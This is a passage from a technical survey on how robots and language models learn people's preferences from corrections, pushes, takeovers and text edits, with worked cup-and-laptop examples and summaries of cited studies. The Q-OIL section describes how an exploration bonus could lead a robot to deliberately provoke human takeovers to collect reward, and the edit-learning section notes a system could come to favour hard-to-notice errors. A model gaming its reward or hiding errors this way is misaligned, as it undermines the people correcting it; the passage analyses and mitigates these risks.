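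Some ambiguities are harmless only while circumstances stay the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even an expert's behaviour cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only by a "potential", a value for each state that a person gains on arriving and loses on leaving, like the points for entering and leaving a room in the previous section. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that adding a potential does not change the predicted behaviour, but that the reward functions with and without it can predict different behaviour if the effects of actions change.

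The cup example has a similar problem. With the old arm, dividing by 0.8 gave the right answer whether the person was anchored or saving effort. If the designers add a motor that makes the arm effortless to push, dividing by 0.8 still gives the right answer for an anchored person, but it wrongly gives 35 cm for someone who had been saving effort.

Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant. However, the proof relies on a known model of how the person chooses, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the problem they describe can persist across any number of environments. Rawat and Rust also cite work showing that some predictions about new situations are the same under every explanation that fits the data.

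### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner could infer people's biases from data, so that designers would not have to choose a model of them. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They considered this a strong assumption, since people probably use different shortcuts in different kinds of task. They also had to assume either that the learner is given the person's objective in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

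Their learner used a neural network designed to imitate planning. Given a map and a set of rewards, the network predicted how the person would move. In the version with known objectives, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 examples with the rewards supplied. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the person's behaviour in 1,000 other examples. In the other version, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

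The simulations covered twelve kinds of people, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, with and without random errors. The table shows the share of the maximum reward a robot would earn by planning with the inferred objective, averaged over all twelve.

| What the learner assumed | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person chooses perfectly | 67% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
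| Unknown bias, but known objectives in some tasks | 90% |
| Unknown bias, but close to optimal | 86% |
| Unknown bias, with neither further assumption | 3% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only with a further assumption. The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since the learner had no information about whether people were pursuing rewards or avoiding them.

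Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the loss from the network's imprecise planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. For a simulated person who chose perfectly, learning the bias achieved about 87%, compared with 98% for an exact planning calculation. Their full results are less one-sided, because the exact calculation averaged only 72% over all twelve kinds of simulated people and fell to 9% for some of those who made random errors.

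For the cup, the same approach would mean learning the person's gain in tasks where the designers know the right distance, then applying it to the laptop. This works only if the person's gain is the same for the laptop as in those tasks.

### What an observer can learn by intervening

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability, which the user has to learn by trying the option. An observer sees which options the user chooses but not whether they succeed, and has to decide whether the user is biased.

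In one version, the user misperceives results at constant rates. For example, they might recognise 75% of successes and mistake 15% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds 60% of the time then seems to succeed 51% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time seems to succeed 27% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeeded 51% and 27% of the time would make choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on choices alone can tell these two users apart better than chance, however many choices it uses. In their simulations, standard classifiers were right 50% of the time even with 800 choices.

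The proof depends on the observer not knowing the results. In the same simulations, an observer that could see the results learned which user was biased. The proof also covers only a constant bias. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias, in which a user who already believes in an option tends to mistake its failures for successes.

Simulations show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making a favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. The observer could tell biased users from unbiased ones with 95% accuracy after about 16 rounds if it also dictated their choices, or about 27 if it waited for them to choose the option themselves. Waiting exposed unbiased users to fewer forced failures, about 10 instead of 16.

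This test can't distinguish every biased user from an unbiased one. A user with a constant bias who sometimes misses successes but always recognises failures sees forced failures just as an unbiased user does. Biechy and colleagues also warn that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice, and argue that nobody should fabricate results for real users.

Correcting a robot differs from this setting in important ways. Biechy and colleagues' users are trying to find out which option is best, whereas a person correcting the cup can see where it is and often knows where it should go. Their users also choose between options instead of adjusting something by degrees. But the ambiguity has the same form:

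perceived success rate = 0.15 + 0.6 × true success rate

final distance of the cup = 2 + 0.8 × wanted distance

The second line applies to a person with a gain of 0.8 when the cup starts at 10 cm. In both cases, an observer who doesn't know the constants cannot work backwards to the quantity on the right. But a robot's designers have an advantage because they can change where the cup starts without deceiving anyone. If it starts at 50 cm, the 2 becomes a 10.

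### Two tests with the cup

Moving the starting point shows whether the person's corrections depend on it. Making the correction effortless shows whether effort is the reason. The three explanations predict these final distances:

| Explanation | Starts at 10 cm | Starts at 50 cm | Starts at 10 cm, no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 26 cm | 26 cm | 26 cm | 26 cm |
| Wants 30 cm, saves effort | 26 cm | 34 cm | 30 cm |
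| Wants 30 cm, anchored | 26 cm | 34 cm | 26 cm |

The two tests together distinguish effort, anchoring and a preference for 26 cm, but both are needed. Starting at 50 cm doesn't separate effort from anchoring, and removing the effort doesn't separate an anchored person from one who wants 26 cm.

The first test also gives the gain and the wanted distance. The starting points are 40 cm apart and the final distances are 8 cm apart, so a fifth of the difference remains and the gain is 0.8. The wanted distance is then 10 + 16 / 0.8 = 30 cm. The second test can detect a mixture of causes. Someone with a = 0.1 and λ = 0.125 also has a gain of 0.8, but would move the cup to 28 cm if pushing took no effort.

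Designers could remove the effort by adding a motor that lets the person move the arm with a fingertip. The person would still have to see the 10 cm path first, or the test would remove the anchor as well. The motor doesn't have to remove all the effort. If it reduced λ from 0.25 to 0.05, someone saving effort would stop at 29 cm, still well above 26 cm. If pushes scatter with a standard deviation of 4 cm, the average of 16 pushes in each condition would have a standard error of 1 cm.

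If the cup starts at 50 cm, some people might leave it there because they only care that it isn't too close, which none of the three explanations predicts. Designers could start it at 20 cm instead, where someone who wants 26 cm would still stop at 26 cm, and people who fit the other two explanations would stop at 28 cm. But moving the starting point by 10 cm instead of 40 cm makes the effect four times smaller, so measuring the gain as precisely would take about 16 times as many pushes.

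A person who defers to the robot would behave like an anchored person in both tests. Designers could distinguish the two by choosing the starting distance at random and telling people that they had done so. Someone who had trusted the robot's judgement would then have no reason to stay close to its path, but anchoring might persist, as it did when people knew that a number came from a wheel of fortune.

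All of these tests assume that the person wants the same distance in each condition, which no number of pushes can prove. Someone might really want 34 cm when the robot starts at 50 cm, perhaps because they dislike interfering with its plans. The assumption is reasonable for a laptop, since spilled coffee spreads just as far whichever path the robot had planned. It is less safe for an email, because reading a draft can change what someone wants to write.

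Straub, Niehues and colleagues study a closely related ambiguity in aiming in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024). A person may fall short of a target because they expect targets to be near, or because they want to avoid overshooting or moving further. In simulations with a single condition, their method separated these causes poorly. Its estimate of one improved when the researchers supplied the true value of the other.

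Varying how clearly people could see the target also helped. When the target is hard to see, people rely more on what they expect, but the effort of reaching it stays the same. With 45 simulated trials at each of two levels of visibility, the method estimated both expectation and effort well. With 90 trials at either level alone, the two estimates were less certain and harder to separate.

The designers could run a similar test for the cup by varying how sure people are about what they want, since anchoring is stronger when people are unsure. For example, they could tell some people how far spilled coffee usually spreads. This should weaken anchoring without making the arm easier to push, but it might also change the distance people want.

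### Calibration tasks

In a calibration task, the designers give the person a known target and measure the gain directly. They might put tape on the table 30 cm from the laptop and ask the person to move the cup there from 10 cm. If the person stops at 26 cm, the gain is 0.8. When the same person later moves the cup from 10 cm to 22 cm to suit their own preference, the learner divides the 12 cm movement by 0.8 to get 15 cm, and infers that they want the cup at 25 cm.

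The cup example uses Shah and colleagues' assumption that some objectives are known, and it resembles the way Ghosal and colleagues estimate β. Economists use the same idea. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that treats winning as the known objective, so researchers can infer how the players believe each type of serve affects their chances.

Calibration is less useful for anchoring. The tape marks where the cup should go, so the person doesn't have to form a judgement that the robot's path could influence. Someone with an a of 0.2 who doesn't mind the effort would move the cup all the way to the tape, and their measured gain would be 1. With their own laptop and no tape, they would stop at 26 cm, and the learner would infer that they want 26 cm.

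A gain caused by effort may not carry over from the calibration task either. Someone who stops at 26 cm when aiming for the tape would push the cup to 27.8 cm to protect their own laptop, if they cared twice as much about it. A learner that still divides by 0.8 would overestimate the intended position as 32.2 cm. If the person had instead tried harder in the calibration task because somebody was watching, the learner would underestimate it.

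There are also more general reasons to doubt that one gain applies everywhere. Shah and colleagues expect biases to differ between kinds of task. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* goes further, assuming that bias can vary with the response a person is judging. A gain measured with tape on a table may therefore be a poor guide to how the same person edits an email.

Designers can't easily check this directly, because they don't know the person's goal. Asking people to state their goals doesn't fully solve the problem, since those reports may also be biased, as Chan and colleagues point out.

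The test with two starting points is a partial check because it measures the gain without a known target. Designers could run it while people pursue their own goals and compare the result with the gain from calibration. If both are 0.8, the calibration has probably carried over. If calibration gives 1 and the other test gives 0.8, the person may be anchored, or they may have put more effort into reaching the tape than they put into their own goals. Repeating the test with an arm that takes no effort to move would help show which explanation is right.

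## Which corrector model a learner should assume

Corrector models differ in how much they let a learner infer from a correction. A learner that infers a lot from each one learns quickly if its model is right but makes large errors if the model is wrong. Suppose the person wants the cup at 30 cm and the robot passes at 10 cm. The table shows what five kinds of learner conclude if the person stops short at 26 cm, and if they push much too hard and reach 54 cm.

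| What the learner assumes | After a push to 26 cm | After a push to 54 cm |
|---|---|---|
| The result is the target | They want 26 cm | They want 54 cm |
| The person saves effort, with a λ of 0.25 | They want 30 cm | They want 65 cm |
| The result is better than the original path | They want more than 18 cm | They want more than 32 cm |
| The push goes in the right direction | They want more than 10 cm | They want more than 10 cm |
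| The size of the push is the cost of the original path | The 10 cm path costs 16 | The 10 cm path costs 44 |

The learner that uses only the direction of the push is right both times but learns very little. The one that assumes each push is an improvement is right about the short push and wrong about the long one, which leaves the cup further from 30 cm than it started. The last learner can't infer where the cup should go until it has data on how far people push from other paths.

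### Assuming only an improvement

In coactive learning, an approach introduced by Shivaswamy and Joachims, the person answers each proposal with something better, which doesn't have to be the best. The approach requires each correction to achieve at least a fixed share s of the possible improvement:

improvement made ≥ s × improvement possible

For the cup, a correction achieves gain × (2 − gain) of the possible improvement in the score. That is 96% for a gain of 0.8 and 75% for a gain of 0.5, because the first few centimetres improve the score most.

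The learner can use the update rule from the first section. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) treats the rule of Losey and colleagues and that of an earlier coactive learner as the same formula. The interpretation changes, though, in that the corrected path no longer has to be what the person wants, as long as they can keep correcting.

A short argument shows why this works. The robot's path was the best one under its own weights, so the corrected path can't score higher under those weights. If it scores higher for the person, the reason must be that the two sets of weights differ, and the update reduces that difference. For a learning rate α:

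new squared error in the weights ≤ old squared error − 2α × improvement + α² × (feature change)²

The squared error can't fall below zero, so large improvements can't continue forever. If the designer chooses α to suit the number of corrections T, adding up the inequality gives a limit on the regret:

average lost score ≤ D × B / (s × √T)

The limit on average loss is only 4% higher for a person with a gain of 0.8 than for someone who corrects perfectly, if the initial error in the weights and the largest feature change in any one correction stay the same. In the cup example, the limit after 100 corrections is about 1.7 points, compared with an initial loss of 10. The actual average would be about 0.5, since the limit also has to cover harder cases.

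The guarantee has two weak points. A person with an intervention threshold of 5 cm stops correcting once the cup is within 5 cm, so the robot may never get closer than that. A correction can also overshoot, and one with a gain above 2 makes the path worse.

A gain above 2 becomes easy to reach as the robot improves. Suppose the person aims for 30 cm and the robot already passes at 28 cm. A push then helps only if it ends between 28 and 32 cm. If the person's pushes scatter with a standard deviation of 4 cm, about 62% fail to improve the path, whereas almost none would fail if the robot started at 10 cm. Smaller pushes are probably more precise, so the real failure rate may be lower.

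Jin and colleagues found this kind of instability in a simulated pendulum that learned from corrections of a fixed size. With the largest corrections, the pendulum's motion nearly matched the desired one after about 30 rounds, and then its error rose sharply. Corrections a fifth smaller did not cause this, but they led the learner to settle on the wrong weights, which happened to produce the right motion. The limit on regret allows this because it applies to the score, not the weights. The wrong weights could still cause trouble when the robot uses them in a different room.

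### Using only the direction

Jin and colleagues' method ignores the size of a correction. The learner keeps the set of weight vectors it has not yet ruled out and plans a path using the centre of that set. When the person pushes, the learner discards every weight vector under which a small push in that direction would have made the path worse.

Suppose the robot initially knows only that the person wants the cup between 10 and 80 cm from the laptop. It tries 45 cm, and the person pushes the cup closer. That leaves 10 to 45 cm, so the robot tries 27.5 cm, and the person pushes the cup away. The robot next tries 36.3, 31.9 and 29.7 cm. Jin and colleagues' result guarantees that, with five unknown weights instead of one, each correction removes at least a fifth of the remaining possibilities.

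Undercorrection from effort or anchoring does no harm here because it doesn't change the direction of the push. Overshoot does no harm either, since a push from 27.5 to 60 cm gives the learner the same information as a push to 29 cm. The intervention threshold still matters, because someone with a threshold of 5 cm would stop correcting once the cup passed at 27.5 cm.

This learner can't recover from a push in the wrong direction. If the person accidentally nudges the cup towards the laptop when it passes at 27.5 cm, the learner permanently rules out 30 cm. In the example with a scatter of 4 cm, about 31% of pushes from 28 cm would go the wrong way. Jin and colleagues therefore let the learner average several corrections before each update, so that only their average direction has to be right. But averaging can create a new problem when someone overshoots. If they push the cup too far and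 then nudge it back during the same run, the two pushes cancel out when the learner counts them equally.

A learner that ignores the size of corrections also learns more slowly at first. After two corrections, it would send the cup past at 36.3 cm, while a literal learner corrected by a person with a gain of 0.8 would already be at 29.2 cm.

Seventeen people compared the two methods in two computer games. In one game they taught a robot arm to avoid an obstacle, and in the other they taught a drone to fly through a gate. They corrected the motion by pressing keys and played five rounds with each method. The method that used the size of a correction measured it by how long they held the key.

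| | Success with direction only | Success with size | Corrections needed with direction only | Corrections needed with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 98% | 80% | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Drone | 94% | 82% | 3.3 | 12.2 |

The correction counts come from successful rounds. The differences are large, but holding down a key is an awkward way to express distance, and people may judge size better with a hand on the robot's arm. The games also required only a path that worked, so they did not test whether the robot could learn a person's preferred distance.

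### Three readings of an edit

An edit to an email has no obvious direction or size. Misra and colleagues prove what a system needs to learn from it under each of the three readings from the first section: as a target to imitate, a preference over the draft, or a cost to reduce.

Imitating human edits can leave an error that more data can't remove. Suppose an editor produces the ideal text with probability at least p, whatever the draft. One round of editing then leaves at most 1 − p of the original gap between the system's writing and an ideal system's. If p is 0.2, up to 80% of the gap can remain, and a system that imitates the edits perfectly will reproduce whatever remains.

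Learning a preference has no such floor, but it needs drafts and edits varied enough to compare the systems that training could produce. The number of edits required grows steeply as training is allowed to move the system further from its original behaviour. Learning from cost needs no assumption about how people choose their edits, but the original system must write good texts reasonably often, and the cost must follow a pattern simple enough to learn.

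Misra and colleagues define the ideal system as the one whose drafts people edit least, with a penalty for moving far from the original system. If everyone edits 80% as much as they should, the draft with the fewest edits is still the right one, so a constant gain does little harm. But an error that nobody corrects doesn't count against a draft, so a tired editor makes every draft look better than it is. In the cup example, a person with a threshold of 5 cm leaves every path between 25 and 35 cm uncorrected, so all of those paths look perfect.

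### An editor who saves effort

The results for imitation and preference depend on an assumption that Misra and colleagues call the balance equation. For any two texts A and B:

P(editing A into B) / P(editing B into A) = P\*(B) / P\*(A)

P\* is the probability that the ideal system would write the text. The equation means that people edit towards better texts more often than away from them, in proportion to how much better the texts are. Misra and colleagues show that such an editor can exist by describing one who is equally likely to end up with a given text whatever the draft was. People who save effort instead stay close to the draft.

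To see how much this matters, suppose an editor is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1 and dislikes effort:

P(editing A into B) = exp(score of B − effort from A to B) / Z(A)

Z(A) is the normaliser, the total of the same exponential over every text the editor could produce from A. If editing A into B takes as much effort as editing B into A, the effort cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

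P(editing A into B) / P(editing B into A) = exp(score of B − score of A) × Z(B) / Z(A)

The balance equation requires the first factor if P\* follows the scores. The second factor is an error that makes the learner overrate texts that are easy to turn into other good texts, because Z is large for a text with many good alternatives close by.

Suppose, for example, that three emails are equally good. Two are formal and differ by a few words, so switching between them takes 1 unit of effort. The third is friendly, and switching between it and either formal one takes 5. Z is about 1.37 for the formal emails and 1.01 for the friendly one. A learner that assumes the balance equation holds will infer that each formal email is about 36% more likely than the friendly one to be what the person wants, although the person likes all three equally.

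In the cup example, the error is milder. For a person with a λ of 0.25, the learner finds the right distance, 30 cm, but overestimates how much the person cares about it by 20%. For the stiff joint, with a λ of 4, it overestimates how much the person cares about height by 80%, so it treats height as 1.5 times as important as distance. A literal learner makes a larger mistake in the other direction, treating distance as four times as important as height.

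These calculations assume unlimited data and equal effort in both directions. When deleting a paragraph is easier than writing one, as it usually is, the effort no longer cancels and the learner also overrates short texts.

### Combining the readings

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference learning on emails and summaries, using a language model to play the user. A "strong" user edited the draft to satisfy every item on a hidden list of preferences. A "weak" user edited for only some of the items each time, a form of undercorrection. After training, every system wrote for a strong user.

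They also tried two combinations. The early ensemble trains one system on both imitation and preference. The late ensemble trains several systems separately and, during use, usually picks the one whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, but occasionally tries the others.

The table shows the average amount of editing relative to draft length, so lower is better. The last column shows how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst setting.

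| Method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.161 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.159 |

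Imitation did worse when users undercorrected, as the theory predicts. On summaries, imitating a weak user was barely better than no training. Preference learning did not get worse with weak users, but on summaries with a strong user it was worse than no training. Systems trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, and the researchers had to cut the repeated text.

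Misra and colleagues recommend the late ensemble because it had the smallest gap in its worst setting. Its lead over the early ensemble was 0.002, far less than the variation between runs, and it was not the best method in any single setting. The early ensemble had the lowest average across the four settings, 0.35 compared with 0.38. When a different language model played the user at test time, the late ensemble again had the smallest worst-case gap (0.086 compared with 0.096) and again was not the best in any single setting.

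Misra and colleagues' experiments involved no people, and they did not run the method that learns from cost because it was too hard to implement. The late ensemble scores systems by how much people edit, so with real users it could come to favour a system whose errors are hard to notice.

### Adjusting trust

Instead of reading less into every correction, a learner can decide which ones to trust. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* estimates β from each push. Like the method of Lourenço and colleagues, it compares the push with the smallest one that would have had the same effect on the features:

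β = n / (2λ × (force² − smallest force²))

Here n is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on effort. A person who pushes sideways to keep a cup upright may move it slightly closer to the table. If the robot knows about the table but not about the cup's angle, the push looks like a very inefficient way to lower the cup, so β is low and the robot updates its weights only slightly. To learn which values of β count as low, the robot needs examples of pushes meant to correct features it knows and of pushes meant to correct features it doesn't.

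In an experiment, 12 people corrected a robot arm in four tasks. When they corrected a feature the robot did not know, adjusting β brought the robot's path closer to the one they were teaching, and people felt the robot learned fewer things they had not intended. When the robot did know the feature, the adjustment made no significant difference.

Like Lourenço and colleagues' method, this one can't detect undercorrection. Correlated features can also cause errors. In a related test with demonstrations, people moved a cup while keeping it away from their body. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop.

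*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* varies β for a different reason. When a person chooses between two answers, a language model estimates the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring. The learner then sets:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − probability of bias)))

The designers choose the threshold θ and the steepness k. A choice that looks biased gets a β near 0 and has little influence, while one that looks sound gets a β near 1.

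The researchers simulated people who picked the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. A chatbot trained with a fixed β of 1 then answered 1.8% of the test questions correctly. With the variable β, it answered 67.6% correctly, up from 42.4% before training. When the simulated people picked the biased answer five times as often as the correct one, the chatbot trained with the variable β still answered 53.5% correctly.

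These results are consistent with the earlier point that β changes the width of the learner's bell curve and not its centre, because some of the simulated choices were correct. If three choices favour the biased answer and one favours the correct answer, the learner will prefer the correct answer as long as the β for that choice is more than three times as high as the β for the others. Suppose a quarter of the pushes on the cup end at 30 cm and the rest at 26 cm. A plain average gives 27 cm, but giving each short push a tenth of the weight of a 30 cm push raises the average to 29.1 cm. If every push stops at 26 cm, no choice of weights will recover 30 cm.

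The learner also has to recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the language model identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points. For the four types it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most 1 point. The test questions had known answers and the researchers used labelled examples to tune the method, but there is no known correct answer against which to check a person's preferred distance from a laptop.

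### Corrections as hints for exploration

All of these learners use corrections to find out what the person wants. Teegavarapu and colleagues give corrections a smaller role. Their robot already receives a reward when it completes its task, and it uses takeovers to decide what to try next. This role suits takeovers because people's actions in their data were often poor examples. The robot's final behaviour also differed from what people had shown it. For example, a person might grasp an object from the left when the robot had found a better way from the right.

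Their algorithm, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to every action the person takes during a takeover, which makes the robot more likely to try similar actions itself. But the bonus could also teach the robot to cause takeovers. Suppose completing the task earns 1 point, each step of a takeover earns a bonus of 0.5, and the robot discounts rewards by 10% per step. A turn towards the laptop that causes a ten-step takeover would then be worth about 2.9 points in bonuses alone, so the robot would choose to cause the takeover rather than complete the task.

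Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of how valuable an action is:

task value = task reward + discounted task value of the next step

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + discounted task value of the next step

The robot chooses actions by their optimistic value. The estimates of optimistic value and task value both use only the task value for what happens next, so the bonus applies to the person's own actions and doesn't spread back to the turn that made the takeover necessary. In simulations, performance fell as the bonus grew when the robot used a single estimate, but stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 when it used two. The robot also imitates the person's actions slightly, which speeds up early learning.

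As takeovers become rarer, the bonus affects a smaller share of the robot's experience, and the task reward increasingly determines what it learns. This assumes that people stop intervening as the robot improves. Someone who keeps making needless corrections would keep pulling the robot towards their own habits.

On a real robot arm, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10 to 50% higher than competing methods in three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. It also needed almost 30% less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues then used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model that controlled two arms. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 50% of attempts, while the strongest competing method always failed. The success rate for pouring coffee beans from a test tube was 70% with Q-OIL and 30% with the competing method.

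One person supervised training in the three one-arm tasks, and the pouring result comes from only ten attempts per method. In simulation, four other people supervised six methods on two tasks, and Q-OIL again came first. Its advantage depended on the quality of the help. When a perfect simulated expert took over, methods that only copied the expert did about as well.

These gains also require a task reward that is separate from the corrections. A sensor can provide one for putting a pen in a bowl by detecting whether the pen is there. But when a robot carries a cup past a laptop, a sensor that detects only whether the cup has arrived would reward passing 10 cm from the laptop as much as passing 30 cm from it. To reward the 30 cm path more, the designers would need to know the distance that the corrections were supposed to reveal.

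Even before a robot meets any users, a designer could pick the wrong algorithm by assuming the wrong model of when people intervene. In simulated comparisons, one competing method improved when takeovers came at random, and another looked best when they followed single bad actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues contrast their own progress-based model with MILE, Korkmaz and Biyik's system, which Wang and Fitzgerald adapted.

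### Physical pushes

For pushes, a good default is to rely on the direction and let the person push again. This still works when people undercorrect, and the designer doesn't need to know whether effort or anchoring is the cause. While the robot is far from the goal, the learner can also use the size of the push, since almost any push in the right direction is then an improvement. Once the person starts pushing the other way, smaller steps will prevent the swings that overshoot causes. Nobody has tested this exact combination. The case for it rests on the mathematics above and on results from the 17 people who played Jin and colleagues' games.

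The learner should also put less trust in pushes that its features can't explain. The evidence for this is the experiment with 12 people. Updating one feature at a time is another defence against side effects, although its results with real people were mixed.

A model of effort is worth adding when the person can push only once, or when a small remaining error matters. The designers should then measure the gain with calibration tasks or two starting points. The evidence for undercorrection comes mostly from studies of reaching and walking, so a gain taken from those studies could make the robot overcompensate.

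### Takeovers

If the robot has a reliable measure of success, the best choice is to treat takeovers as hints, as Q-OIL does. The learner can then benefit from clumsy help without copying it. The evidence includes real robots but very few supervisors.

Without a measure of success, the learner has to infer the objective from the takeover. Assuming that the corrected path was better than the planned one is safer than assuming that the person's actions were ideal. Wang and Fitzgerald compared the two paths using data from 120 people. Their approach is a good starting point, though they have not shown that the learned preferences improve a robot's behaviour. The learner can also use a progress-based model of takeovers to decide which earlier actions were at fault. It should treat uncorrected behaviour as approval only to the extent that the person was watching.

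### Text edits

A system that learns from edits should combine preference learning with imitation. Preference learning makes it more robust when people fix only part of a draft, and imitation teaches it what a finished text looks like. In Misra and colleagues' experiments, this combination (an early ensemble) did much better than either method alone on summaries, but worse than preference learning alone on emails from weak users. Designers should therefore compare it with preference learning on their own data.

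Neither reading protects against edits based on information the system lacks, so those edits should be filtered out first, as they were for the clinical notes. The evidence for filtering comes from edits simulated with real clinicians' summaries, while the evidence for combining the readings comes entirely from simulated users.

Designers should not judge the result only by how much people edit, because anchoring and fatigue both reduce editing without improving the text. A small set of texts that people wrote without seeing a draft would provide a better test.

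### Label review

The learner should treat an accepted suggestion as weaker evidence than a label someone chose without a suggestion. How much weaker depends on how often reviewers catch each kind of error. Suppose 30% of the suggestions are wrong and reviewers needlessly change 5% of the correct ones. If they catch 82% of the errors, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with swapped digits, an accepted suggestion is correct 92% of the time. If they catch only 31%, as the participants did with errors that required knowledge of the rules, it is correct 76% of the time.

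Designers can estimate these rates from a random sample that people label without suggestions, preferably with experts checking the difficult cases. The learner can then give each accepted label the corresponding probability instead of treating it as certain. A single β for all reviewers would not distinguish between the two kinds of error.

A language model could also flag labels that look anchored, much as the variable β method flags biased choices. It would need testing first, because it might fail to flag errors that another model suggested.

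Schroeder and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that suggestions influence reviewers, and Beck and colleagues' is good evidence that reviewers miss some kinds of error far more often than others. Neither team trained a model on the resulting labels, so the advice on how a learner should weigh those labels is based on probability theory rather than a direct test.
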